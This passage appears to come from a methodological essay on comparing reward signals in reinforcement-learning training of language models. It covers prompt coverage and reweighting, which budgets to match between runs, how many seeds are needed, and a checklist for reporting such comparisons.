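Like DPPO's correction, the method fails for prompts that one run never used, such as the 300 unsolved prompts under the exact verifier. Geneticists face the same limit when study volunteers don't represent the population. *Navigating Selection Bias in Genome-wide Association Studies (GWAS)* (2026) explains that everyone must have had some chance of joining, because otherwise the weights become unstable or infinite. An experiment can avoid this problem by dropping the 300 prompts from both runs and limiting its conclusion to the other 700.

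The large factors also reduce the effective sample size. If each of the few easy mixed groups counted 13 times, the 289 mixed groups from one pass would be equivalent to only about 105 equally weighted ones by Kish's formula.

Reweighting can also leave much of a bias in place when the weights rest on too little information. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) gives an example from model testing rather than training. Researchers who study whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer often look only at correct answers, which raises the measured rate. The rate was 50.7% on all answers and about seven points higher on correct ones. Weights based on the number of steps in each problem removed only 23% to 34% of the difference. No weight was above 4, so extreme weights do not explain why most of the difference remained.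 For prompts, the equivalent mistake would be to weight by pass rate alone and ignore topic, answer length or the quality of the stored answer.

### Which budgets to match

Even in a well-designed comparison, the experimenter has to decide what "the same amount of training" means. Suppose every update uses 128 mixed groups of eight answers. In the invented pool, an exact verifier produces mixed groups on 29% of prompts, while a coin-flip reward produces them on 99%.

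| Matched quantity | Exact verifier | Coin flip |
|---|---|---|
| 128 mixed groups | 443 prompts, 3,544 answers | 129 prompts, 1,032 answers |
| 443 prompts | 128 mixed groups | 439 mixed groups |

If both runs use 128 mixed groups per update, the verifier's run goes through the dataset more than three times as fast and generates more than three times as many answers. If both sample 443 prompts, the coin-flip run gets more than three times as many mixed groups. The coin-flip run could match the verifier's run on prompts, answers and mixed groups used by sampling 443 prompts and training on a random 128 of its mixed groups. But this would discard 311 usable groups, and a team that only wanted the best model wouldn't train that way. Tokens and computing time could still differ, because the two models may generate answers of different lengths.

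The choice of what to hold equal between runs can reverse a result. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, the dense reward beat plain GRPO by 1.5 points after the same number of updates, but was 7.8 points behind after the same training time and 14.3 behind after the same number of generated tokens. Dynamic sampling also scored 1.8 points below plain GRPO at equal tokens on Qwen3 models, because the answers it discarded counted towards its budget. To support a claim about the reward's direct effect, the runs should match in mixed groups as well as updates.

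Two rewards can also move the model by different amounts per update. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) notes that REINFORCE leave-one-out doesn't normalise its advantages, so a reward model whose scores vary more within a prompt acts like a higher learning rate. The researchers checked for this by repeating some of their runs with rescaled rewards. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference within each group, but the best learning rate can still depend on the reward and the prompts. In the dense-reward study, doubling plain GRPO's learning rate on Qwen3-0.6B raised accuracy by 1.9 points, matching the prompt filter. Researchers who tune only one of the two methods they compare could easily attribute a gain of that size to the reward or the prompts.

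### How many runs?

The crossed design needs many runs because the interaction is estimated from four averages, each of which is noisy. Suppose the final score varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points. An 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference between two cells then requires about 16 runs in each. The same chance of detecting a 2-point interaction requires about 32 runs in each of the four cells, or 128 in total.

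Using small models makes this many runs practical. The dense-reward study made 1,668 runs on six models with up to 4 billion parameters. Many of its comparisons used 24 seeds, and the researchers wrote down their hypotheses and main comparisons before each study began. They needed 60 pairs of runs to estimate the filter's gain on Qwen2.5-1.5B as 0.8 points, with a 95% interval of 0.4 to 1.1.

With fewer runs, a null result is weak evidence of no effect. Chakma and colleagues trained models after removing hard prompts under two definitions of "hard". One removed 5.0% of the usable training signal and the other 27.6%, yet accuracy on new problems differed by less than a point. A fairly large change in coverage may do little harm, but with five seeds for each definition, the experiment couldn't reliably detect a difference that small, and they don't claim the two are equivalent.

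Baroian and Berger warn against testing GRPO methods only on Qwen2.5-Math, because that model improves even with spurious rewards, which can invalidate a comparison.

### A reporting checklist

A paper that compares rewards should report:

- the starting models, from more than one family, and any filter applied to the prompts before training
- for each run, the prompts sampled, the mixed groups, the distinct coverage and the effective number of prompts
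- the overlap in contributing prompts between the two rewards, and between two runs with the same reward
- coverage by difficulty, with the number of answers behind each difficulty label
- both rewards' scores for the same answers at the start, middle and end of training
- updates, generated tokens and training time, including discarded answers, and which of these the runs have in common
- the learning rates tried for each reward
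- the score of every seed, and the rule for choosing the checkpoint
- whether the claim concerns the whole recipe or the reward's direct effect
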